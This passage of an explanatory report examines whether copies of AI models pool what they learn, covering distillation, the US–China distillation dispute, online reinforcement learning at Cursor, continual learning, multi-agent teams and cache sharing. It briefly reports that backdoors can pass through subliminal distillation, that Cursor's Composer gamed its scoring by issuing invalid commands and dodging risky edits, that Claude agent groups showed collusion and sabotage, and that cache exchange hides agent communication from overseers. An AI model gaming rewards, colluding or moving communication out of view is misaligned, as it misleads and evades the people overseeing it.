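Transfer is therefore possible without a shared start, but the effect is much weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the students' language ability. Part of the signal did not depend on the models' weights. Tang and colleagues generated random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared, and these produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. They also found transfer when they trained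 all the weights, contrary to Nief and colleagues.

The result changed when the students received the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and copies had no consistent advantage. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the animal's own name. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply.

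Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions that backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) can pass to students in the same way. So a developer who distils from a copy of its own model may pass on faults that nobody could find by inspecting the text.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In 2026, distillation became a dispute between governments. Early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of training on their models' outputs on a large scale, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that, according to CyberScoop, names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba,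 and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Distillation is legal and common outside China too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

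A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The known amounts of distilled data are small compared with a training corpus. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* lists the numbers from Anthropic's accusation, including more than 13 million exchanges for the company MiniMax and 3.4 million for Moonshot. If each of MiniMax's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 13 billion, about 0.13% of the ten trillion tokens on which a large model might train. The experiments with skills show that such an amount can still matter a great deal, since DeepSeek's students improved after training on only 800,000 samples. Interconnects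 expects DeepSeek's smaller use of Anthropic's model to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Chinese companies could pay experts to write the same material, but getting it from models is much cheaper.

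The gap in computing power makes the American suspicion understandable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI also finds that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. Distillation could partly explain this short lag, because it lets a company skip much of the costly search for a good way to solve problems. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because it can't replace the initial training on trillions of tokens.

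Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last once American companies get better at detecting distillation. Better detection would be a fair test of this only if the Chinese companies had no other models to distill from. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to use for this, which removes the need for American ones. Measuring how much the American outputs contribute would require training the same model with and without them.

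## Do AI systems in use today pool what they learn?

Copies of an AI model pool what they learn during training, but they mostly stop once people start using the model. The copies of a chatbot that answer the public normally have fixed weights, so what a user teaches one copy doesn't reach the others. A few companies retrain a model on its users' reactions, in one case every few hours. When copies work together on a task, they share their findings mainly as text.

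### What a copy keeps from a conversation

If a user tells a chatbot a museum's new address, the copy in that conversation can use it until the conversation ends, because it predicts each new token from text that includes the earlier messages. But its weights don't change, and the chatbot still gives the old address in everyone else's conversations.

Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to that user's later conversations. If a user mentions a new address, the chatbot may save it this way, as text rather than in the model's weights. The company may also include the conversation in the training data for its next model, and only then could the address reach every copy of that model.

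The same is true of *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), an agent is in practice as capable on its last day of use as on its first.

### Pooling before release

The clearest case of pooling is pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, in which copies average their gradients after every step.

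Reinforcement learning is closer to what people mean by learning from experience, because the copies try things out. Many copies attempt different tasks, and every copy receives the same update, based on all their scores. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trained its programming model with reinforcement learning. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the model worked on real software problems in large codebases, using search and editing tools.

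If one copy earns a high score by running the tests before it edits the code, the update makes all the copies slightly more likely to do the same. One success among thousands of attempts has little influence, so a method becomes common only if it keeps earning high scores.

### Training on what users do

Cursor continues this process after release. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and that the company trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject.

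Cursor later did the same with Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, which produces billions of tokens.
2. Software converts their reactions into scores.
3. The training system uses the scores to adjust all the weights.
4. The company runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it has not become worse.
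5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The copies that serve users have fixed weights between updates. But a programmer using the model in the afternoon can benefit from how other programmers reacted to its output that morning. Among widely used products, this is the closest to Hinton's picture of copies pooling what they learn.

The measured gains are modest. When the company compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses were 10.3% faster. These figures don't show how much the gains add up over many cycles. Jackson and colleagues say the signal from users is noisy and progress requires large batches. This is to be expected if each reaction, such as keeping or undoing an edit, carries only about one bit of information.

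Pooling also spreads bad habits to every copy. At first, Cursor discarded attempts in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a low score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the scoring.

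Phone keyboards come closer to Hinton's description in one respect, because the copies themselves learn. In 2017, Google began testing federated averaging in Gboard, its Android keyboard, with each phone training a prediction model on what its owner types. These models are tiny compared with a chatbot, so this shows that copies can pool what they learn from use, but not that it would work for a large model.

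### Why most companies keep the weights fixed

Privacy is one reason not to pool what AI systems learn from users. With federated averaging, typed text stays on the phone, but the weight changes the phone sends can still reveal something about that text. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting each phone's influence on the average and adding random noise to it. A chatbot that learned directly from conversations would be riskier, because language models memorise some passages of their training text. One user's private details could turn up in the chatbot's answers to another user.

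After every update, it is also unclear whether earlier safety tests still apply. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this, more than computing time, is the main drawback of letting a released model learn. After release, a model file accumulates benchmark results, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, and increasingly an outside body's approval. All of these apply to the exact numbers in the file. The paper proposes a way of training that provably leaves the stored 4-bit numbers unchanged. But a model that has learned something behaves differently in some situations, so the old test results would not be fully valid even if the file stayed the same.

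Mistakes in weights are also harder to undo than mistakes in text. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares a model that learns with one that looks things up in documents. Someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove something harmful that the weights have absorbed.

Cursor can update its model so often partly because it has one product and can check each version quickly with automatic tests. A general chatbot can fail in far more ways, so testing it takes longer.

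### Forgetting

Even without these concerns, learning after release would be technically difficult, because a network that trains on something new tends to lose what it learned before. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual learning* means learning one thing after another without it.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that "zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. After teaching the last fact, they asked the models about the first 19, including questions that required reasoning, such as whether a zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

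When each fact appeared in the training data only as the same statement in two formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When each fact came with 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Distillation with the same varied prompts did worse than direct training on the examples, scoring between 13% and 31%.

O'Neill and colleagues then varied the training of one fact and of the ten facts that followed it separately. What mattered was how the model learned the later facts:

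| Training for the earlier fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching a fact well therefore did not protect it from careless training afterwards. Some trace of the old facts remained, however. In 54 cases where the model taught by repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating the fact.

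Losing more than half of 19 facts is a poor result for a system that would have to learn from millions of conversations. But the result is for models with 4 to 8 billion weights learning facts one at a time, which is the hardest case. Pooling may help, because an update calculated from many users at once has to suit all of them rather than a single new fact. That may be one reason Cursor's frequent updates work. Another may be that they adjust how the model behaves rather than teach it specific facts.

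*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on an online forum, argues that models may start learning in their weights after release sooner than most people assume. It also warns that much AI safety research assumes fixed weights. The experiment with invented facts suggests that better training data can bring large gains, but that the problem remains unsolved.

### Sharing through notes

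A simpler way for a model to learn after release is to write down what it learns. In the invented-fact experiment, the original model answered 91% of the questions correctly, by a lenient standard, when its prompt contained the relevant fact. Copies with fixed weights can also pool what they learn by writing notes to a shared store of text that they all read.

Tablan and colleagues tested this with agents that handled requests from simulated bank customers. The agents used Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. An agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After each conversation, it wrote one rule for handling similar cases, which it could look up later. Compared with an agent without notes, its success rate was 1.6 times as high when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as high when it also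 received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

These gains come partly from the agent remembering answers to questions it had seen before, because every task came up four times. Even so, of the 84 tasks that the agent without notes never solved, the agent with notes and corrections solved only 22. It failed the other 62 on all four attempts, even though it received the right actions after each failure, so a written rule evidently conveys much less than the ability to do the task.

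One advantage of notes over weights is that different models can use them. Mistral Large succeeded 22.4 percentage points more often when it read notes written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude gained 6.6 points from Mistral's notes. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they cite other research in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did with no notes.

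### Teams of copies

Companies increasingly run many copies of one model on the same project. These copies have identical weights, but they communicate much as human colleagues do, through files, messages and shared task lists. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in which 16 agents worked on the same code without active human supervision. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system.

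Larger teams of agents have worked on mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports on the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how statements depended on each other and what remained to be proved.

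In November 2026, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a second run with 1,000 agents and no such platform. One agent led and 999 helped. Each worked on its own virtual machine without internet access, and they shared their work in two places:

- a Git repository, a store of files that keeps track of changes, where they submitted finished proofs
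- a database in which they claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded what they had completed

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Its proof was one-seventh as long as the September proof and took a third as many tokens to produce. Anthropic helped by giving the team 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the earlier proof.

A third of the original 6 billion tokens is about 2 billion, or 2 million per agent. If every agent read everything the team wrote, each would read a thousand times as many tokens as it wrote. Copies that average their gradients don't have to do this reading.

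The team could succeed without reading everything because mathematical results are unusually easy to share in writing. Once a computer has checked a lemma, an agent can use it after reading only the statement, which may be one line long. Most other work has no such guarantee, so an agent may have to check a colleague's result before relying on it. Short notes could also convey more between identical copies than between people, because the copies interpret them the same way.

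The run did not change the model's weights. The new knowledge was in the files and the database, where another team could read it or Anthropic could use it as training data.

Copies of one model don't automatically cooperate well, either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one calls another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle when they interact as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy. The company's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

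### Passing internal states instead of text

While a transformer processes text, it stores lists of numbers for every token at every layer, called the *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values"), so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Agents normally turn their internal states into words, which other agents convert back into internal states. Several research groups have tried passing the cache directly between agents instead.

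In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built teams of agents that all used the same model. Instead of writing text, each agent except the last feeds its final layer's output back in as its next input, typically for 40 to 80 steps, and then passes its whole cache to the next agent. The last agent writes the answer. The agents need no extra training to use each other's caches, because they have the same weights and so represent information in the same way.

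If the cache comes from ordinary text, the receiver could have calculated it by reading the text, so passing it on just saves computation, as sharing gradients does between copies in training. The states from the silent steps are different because no text corresponds to them exactly.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models, such as one from the Qwen family and one from Llama or Gemma. Two such models represent the same sentence with different numbers, so the researchers trained a network for each pair to translate the sender's cache and add the result to the receiver's. The weights of both models stay the same.

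| | Zou and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | the same model throughout | can differ in size and family |
| Extra training | none | a connecting network for each pair |
| Accuracy compared with exchanging text | 2.8% to 4.6% higher on average | 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher |
| Speed compared with exchanging text | 4 to 4.3 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast on average |

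The gains in speed are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Zou and colleagues compared text-based and silent teams of agents working in a chain, on six tasks with three sizes of model. The text-based teams were slightly more accurate in four of the 18 comparisons and tied in one. The silent teams led by 0.2 to 5.4 percentage points in the other 13.

The accuracy gains in Fu and colleagues' experiments also come only partly from the second model. Their receiver was a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. These are its average scores on four multiple-choice tests:

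| What the receiver had to work with | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only its own cache | 37.0% |
| Only its own cache, after further training on the same data as the connecting network | 41.5% |
| Text from a different model | 42.6% |
| The cache of another copy of itself | 46.4% |
| The cache of a different model | 48.0% |

Using the cache of a second copy of the receiver raised the score by 9.4 points, even though the copy has no knowledge that the receiver lacks. The different model's cache added only another 1.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the connecting network, which, at 478 million weights, was almost as large as the receiver. Text exchange had no such training, so the comparison with text is somewhat unfair.

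Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a much weaker sender can mislead a stronger receiver, and that connecting more than two models is still an open problem because of the training required. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes a method that avoids training for each pair by feeding one model's reasoning into another through the part that normally processes images.

These methods all require access to a model's internal states, which companies usually don't provide for closed models. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) suggests converting each agent's written reply into a list of numbers as a substitute. The list can't contain more information than the reply, so this approach loses the main advantage of passing internal states.

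A developer could still use cache exchange among copies of its own model, but people could no longer directly read what the agents pass to one another. In Anthropic's 1,000-agent run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor later reviewed every action. Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode that turns the agents' unwritten steps into readable text.

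## Does the ability to share make digital learning better than the brain's?

Sharing lets a digital system get through more data in less time, but it doesn't help the system learn more from each example. A language model knows more than any person largely because it processes thousands of times as much text. Sharing should matter most for skills that require practice in the real world, because no copy can practise faster than real time.

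### Sharing and packing

Hinton thinks digital learning is better because copies can share what they learn and because backpropagation packs more knowledge into each connection. The abstract of his Cambridge lecture, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, presents these as separate arguments. In Stockholm in December 2024, the University of Toronto reported, he based his conclusion on sharing alone. In a 2023 television interview with Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, he gave only the second reason. He said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more. To Hinton, this suggests they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

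Sharing can't explain how so much knowledge fits into a trillion weights, because every copy has to store all of it. A single copy that read the same text in sequence would learn about as much. In the main DiLoCo experiment, such a copy did slightly better than eight copies that shared what they learned.

Sharing saves time. In the run by Lidin and colleagues, each participant processed almost 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed, one copy would need about 32 years to read ten trillion tokens, and 120 copies would need about 100 days if they lost nothing by sharing. A person reading five tokens per second would need more than 60,000 years. A single copy is therefore fast enough to read that much text within a human lifetime, and sharing makes it practical.

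A different weakness of the packing argument is that a learner can't store more than it receives. A person may receive 2.4 billion bits through language by the age of 20, which is only one bit for every 40,000 connections in the brain. Even a perfect learning procedure would leave nearly all of those connections with no knowledge from language to store. People also use their connections to see, move and remember, which a test of facts doesn't measure.

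This fits Hinton's point on *StarTalk* in February 2026 that brains have many connections and little experience, while models have few connections and a lot of experience. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he counts this as one reason to think the brain might not use backpropagation. The table puts his comparison next to the amounts of text mentioned earlier.

| | Person aged 20 | Large language model |
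|---|---|---|
| Connections | 100 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Words or tokens received | at most 400 million | 10 trillion |
| Connections per word or token | 250,000 | 0.1 |

On this view, each system suits its own situation, and the number of facts per connection doesn't show which learns better. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much each learns from the same experience.

The copies also learned from text that people had already written. At an MIT panel in October 2023, transcribed by CBMM (2023), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. People had spent decades building up a store of knowledge that AI developers could simply use. Without it, even thousands of copies that shared perfectly would have learned far less.

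### Words read and words heard

Estimates of how much language people hear vary severalfold. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million words for an average college-age person.

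These differences are small next to the gap between people and models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes that a child hears 30,000 words a day and counts a token as roughly a word. At that rate, the training text of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) equals 730 years of listening. The table applies the same rate to Google's BERT and DeepMind's Chinchilla, using the amounts of training text given in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), and to a training run of ten trillion tokens.

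| Model | Words or tokens | Years of a child's listening |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.3 billion | 300 |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 130,000 |
| A run of ten trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 910,000 |

A model doesn't need all of this text to learn a language. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a Pythia model with 160 million weights was trained on about 300 billion tokens and then scored 74% on a grammar test, where guessing would score about 50%. Its training text was still 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as the roughly 100 million words a child has heard by the age of 13. The paper describes this comparison as only illustrative, since children also see, touch and interact with the things people talk to them about. A model this small may also need more text than a larger one would.

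Other researchers have trained models on as little language as a child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos recorded around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more of this data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but their gains on meaning and world knowledge were smaller than those of models trained on synthetic text. Much of the extra text in a large training run may therefore go towards the facts about the world that make a chatbot seem to know everything.

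### How much each example teaches

Copies that average their gradients learn only as much as one network trained with a larger batch. Sharing therefore can't raise the amount learned per example, which falls once the batch exceeds the critical size.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared how children and models gain from extra language. He used reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. At three or more ages, the parents had marked which words on a list their child said. In his model, the odds that a child uses a particular word grow with age t:

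odds = C × (t / a₀)^κ

C depends on the child and the word, and a₀ is a fixed reference age. Every hour of listening counts equally if κ is 1, and later hours count for more if κ is greater than 1. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds rise about sevenfold between 20 and 24 months, compared with 1.2-fold if κ were 1. In his example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

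Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. For individual words, κ was around 1, so the models showed no acceleration. He also compared the learners' overall progress, starting from a common formula for the loss of a language model trained on an amount of data D:

loss = E + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no learner could remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, which would be half if β were 0.3. Ten copies that share what they learn can supply ten times the data, which moves a model further along this curve but doesn't change the curve's shape. By contrast, individual children removed a growing fraction of their remaining loss as they got older.

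Frank suggests that older children process speech faster and use the words they know to work out new ones. He cautions that his evidence relies on statistical fits and parents' reports, not on an experiment that changed how children learn.

At the MIT panel, Hinton answered the general charge that networks learn inefficiently by saying that people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing. He said the difference in how many examples they need for a new task is much smaller when the network is a large language model that already knows a great deal. Frank accepts that models develop the ability to learn new tasks from fewer examples, but says that developing it typically takes vastly more data than children receive.

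Hinton's answer also weakens his argument about sharing. When a model picks up a task from a few examples in a conversation, the learning is in its activations, and averaging weights doesn't pass those on. In the experiment with invented facts, models did far better with a fact in the prompt than after training on it. Copies can share this kind of learning through notes or by exchanging their caches, but each copy must then keep that material available to use it.

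Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the gap between models and people is fundamental. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that evolution might explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for it to explain those skills, so people may have a better way of learning. He added that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make them harder to match. He cited no measurements. Models have become much more capable since, but that alone doesn't show how much they learn per example.

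The brain also seems better at learning one new thing without damaging the rest. In *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Burger, Ahmad and Fusi discuss someone who repairs an uneven step on the basement stairs. The person stumbles on the next trip down, but by the third or fourth the new step feels normal. Ahmad, whose company Numenta studies the brain, stresses that this update leaves everything else the person knows intact. Neural networks have trouble doing this, as the experiments on forgetting showed.

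### The energy cost of exact copies

Hinton thinks digital systems need a lot of energy to make exact copying possible. At the MIT panel, he said digital intelligence is probably a better form of intelligence, but that it "couldn't evolve because it's so energy-intensive". *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off between saving energy and being able to copy what a network has learned.

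Training a model with a trillion weights would use roughly as much energy per token as a brain uses per word it hears. Suppose each GPU in Lidin and colleagues' run drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Eight GPUs would then use about 1.2 joules per token to train a model with 72 billion weights. If energy use grows in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 17 joules per token. A 30-watt brain listening to 160 words a minute uses about 11 joules per word.

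The model uses about 9,000 times as much total energy as a brain, mainly because it processes so much more text. Ten trillion tokens at 17 joules each come to about 47 gigawatt-hours, while a brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. This calculation leaves out trial runs and counts all of the brain's energy use as going to listening.

Analog chips could use less energy per operation, but the savings are hard to achieve. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that a network still has to store its activity digitally, and that converting analog signals to digital ones takes up most of the chip's area and power. Noise also builds up from layer to layer. As a possible solution, the paper tests networks whose units are only on or off, trained with Hinton's forward-forward procedure, which needs no backward pass. These networks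 were about as accurate as versions with finely graded units, but forward-forward is less effective than backpropagation.

Others doubt that efficient hardware has to rule out copying. In comments on the February 2023 forum post *Hinton*, one writer argues that most of the saving would come from doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored, which avoids moving data and works on chips whose contents can be copied. Another argues that being able to duplicate a trained model is worth more than cheaper power, unless analog hardware is several orders of magnitude cheaper. A third possibility is to copy an analog chip's weights imperfectly and then use distillation to correct the differences. None of the commenters tested these ideas.

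Some experiments on averaging also support this. Copies still pooled what they learned after training separately for hundreds of steps or rounding their changes to two bits. Averaging therefore tolerates some imprecision, though those experiments did not test weights that behave differently on each chip.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Identical copies also make identical mistakes, so asking many of them is a poor way to check an answer. If k forecasters have equally large errors and the correlation between any two is ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to this share of one forecaster's:

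ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

With no correlation, 100 forecasters cut the variance to 1%. With a correlation of 1, adding forecasters changes nothing.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this correlation for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At 0.78, averaging the forecasts of any number of such models would leave at least 78% of a single model's error variance, about the same as averaging 1.3 independent forecasters. These models come from three companies, so copies of one model should make even more similar errors.

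The figures probably overstate how many faults the models share. Two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always have the same error, although neither has made a mistake. Some questions may also have leaked into the training data, as the study notes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Under some reasonable choices of that expected level, the excess "can virtually disappear".

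Shared errors matter most when many people rely on the same system. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can suit each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. For example, if every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply.

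Developers can make copies differ. On *StarTalk*, Hinton described work at Microsoft in which copies of one model took on different roles, discussed medical cases, and together diagnosed better than most doctors. When Sutskever was asked what a company would gain from a million copies of himself, he expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently". He attributes the similarity between today's models to their training on the same text, and expects reinforcement learning to make them differ more.

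Frequent averaging limits the value of sharing because it gives every copy the same blind spots as well as the same knowledge. People teach one another slowly and imperfectly, so they keep more of their differences.

### Forecasts built on pooling

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* quoted in January 2025, describes an imagined company whose workers and managers are all AIs. A central model, named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, sends out specialised copies and later reabsorbs what they have learned. Patel expects it to use written summaries, shared internal states and direct edits to the weights, as well as averaging. He said he was 25% sure that such firms would work roughly like this.

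The merging experiments don't support Patel's claim that the firm would perfectly preserve all the practical knowledge of millions of copies. Merges lost part of what the specialists had learned, especially the hard, unusual examples, which are the kind of detail an experienced worker knows. Passing on internal states is more promising, but researchers have tested it mainly with a few agents at a time. Patel suggests in a footnote that limiting the number of tokens models can use to communicate could be useful, because it makes them compress what they know into insights.

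In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever described releasing a system like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", eager but without much knowledge, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel went further, saying that if instances of one model learned every job in the economy at once and combined what they learned, the model would in effect be superintelligent without ever improving its own design. Patel presented this as Sutskever's vision, but Sutskever agreed with only part of it. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible, and expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

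Sutskever doubted that one company's model would learn every job. He expected companies to specialise, because each would spend heavily on becoming expert in one field and others would not want to repeat the effort. Patel objected that a company with such a learner could simply put an instance in each job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was that things would turn out differently. The difficulty of merging many specialists gives his view some support. Distillation weakens it, since a rival can use it to acquire a skill far more cheaply than by learning it from scratch. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that current methods would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing.

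Hinton infers greater intelligence from better learning. The Cambridge abstract concludes that digital computation may soon be "much more intelligent than us". But knowing more doesn't automatically make a system more intelligent, and his best explanation of the link is about how networks store knowledge. On *StarTalk* he argued that a network can fit so much knowledge into a trillion connections only by finding what different things have in common, and that this is a source of creativity. For example, he once asked GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb, and it answered that both involve a chain reaction. Sharing helps by supplying a wide range of material, but a single network that read the same material would face the same pressure to find common features.

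In 2026 he was also more cautious about timing. He suspected that AI would eventually surpass people at everything, one area at a time, but said he didn't know whether runaway self-improvement was real or imminent.

### Where sharing would matter most

A faster computer can do the work of many copies when a model learns from text, but not when it learns from practice in the real world. A car takes an hour to gather an hour of driving experience, however fast its chips are, so the only way to gather experience faster is to run more cars.

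Suppose a network needs m times as many examples as a person to learn a skill, gets through them s times as fast, and has k copies that learn from different examples. If the copies lose nothing by sharing, the time they need, as a multiple of the person's, is:

m / (s × k)

Sutskever mentions that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. If a network needed 10,000 hours, m would be 1,000 and s would be 1. One car would have to drive without a break for more than a year, but a thousand cars that shared what they learned would finish in ten hours. Together they would still need a thousand times as much experience as the teenager, but no more time. Patel points to Tesla, whose driving software can learn from the records of millions of drivers. At the MIT panel, Hassabis suggested farms of robot arms as a source of training data.

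The same reasoning applies to experiments. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, argued on the panel that a system can learn which things occur together by reading, but has to intervene in the world to learn what causes what. Different copies could run different experiments and share the results, which they could not get by reading because nobody has done those experiments before.

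Copies can also create new experience inside a computer. Hinton gives the example of Go, where early neural-network programs imitated expert players and so could never become much better than them. Later programs played against themselves and improved far beyond any person. He thinks language models could do something similar by reasoning from what they believe and correcting the contradictions they find, and that Google's Gemini is starting to work this way. Sutskever considers self-play too narrow because it mainly teaches skills such as negotiation and strategy.

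Sharing also helps only when what one copy learns is useful to the others. If a household robot learns how to grip a wet glass, every other robot can use that skill. But if it learns the height of a step in its owner's basement, averaging that lesson into every copy could make the others stumble on their own stairs. Most released models can't yet pool either kind of lesson in their weights, because those weights stay fixed.
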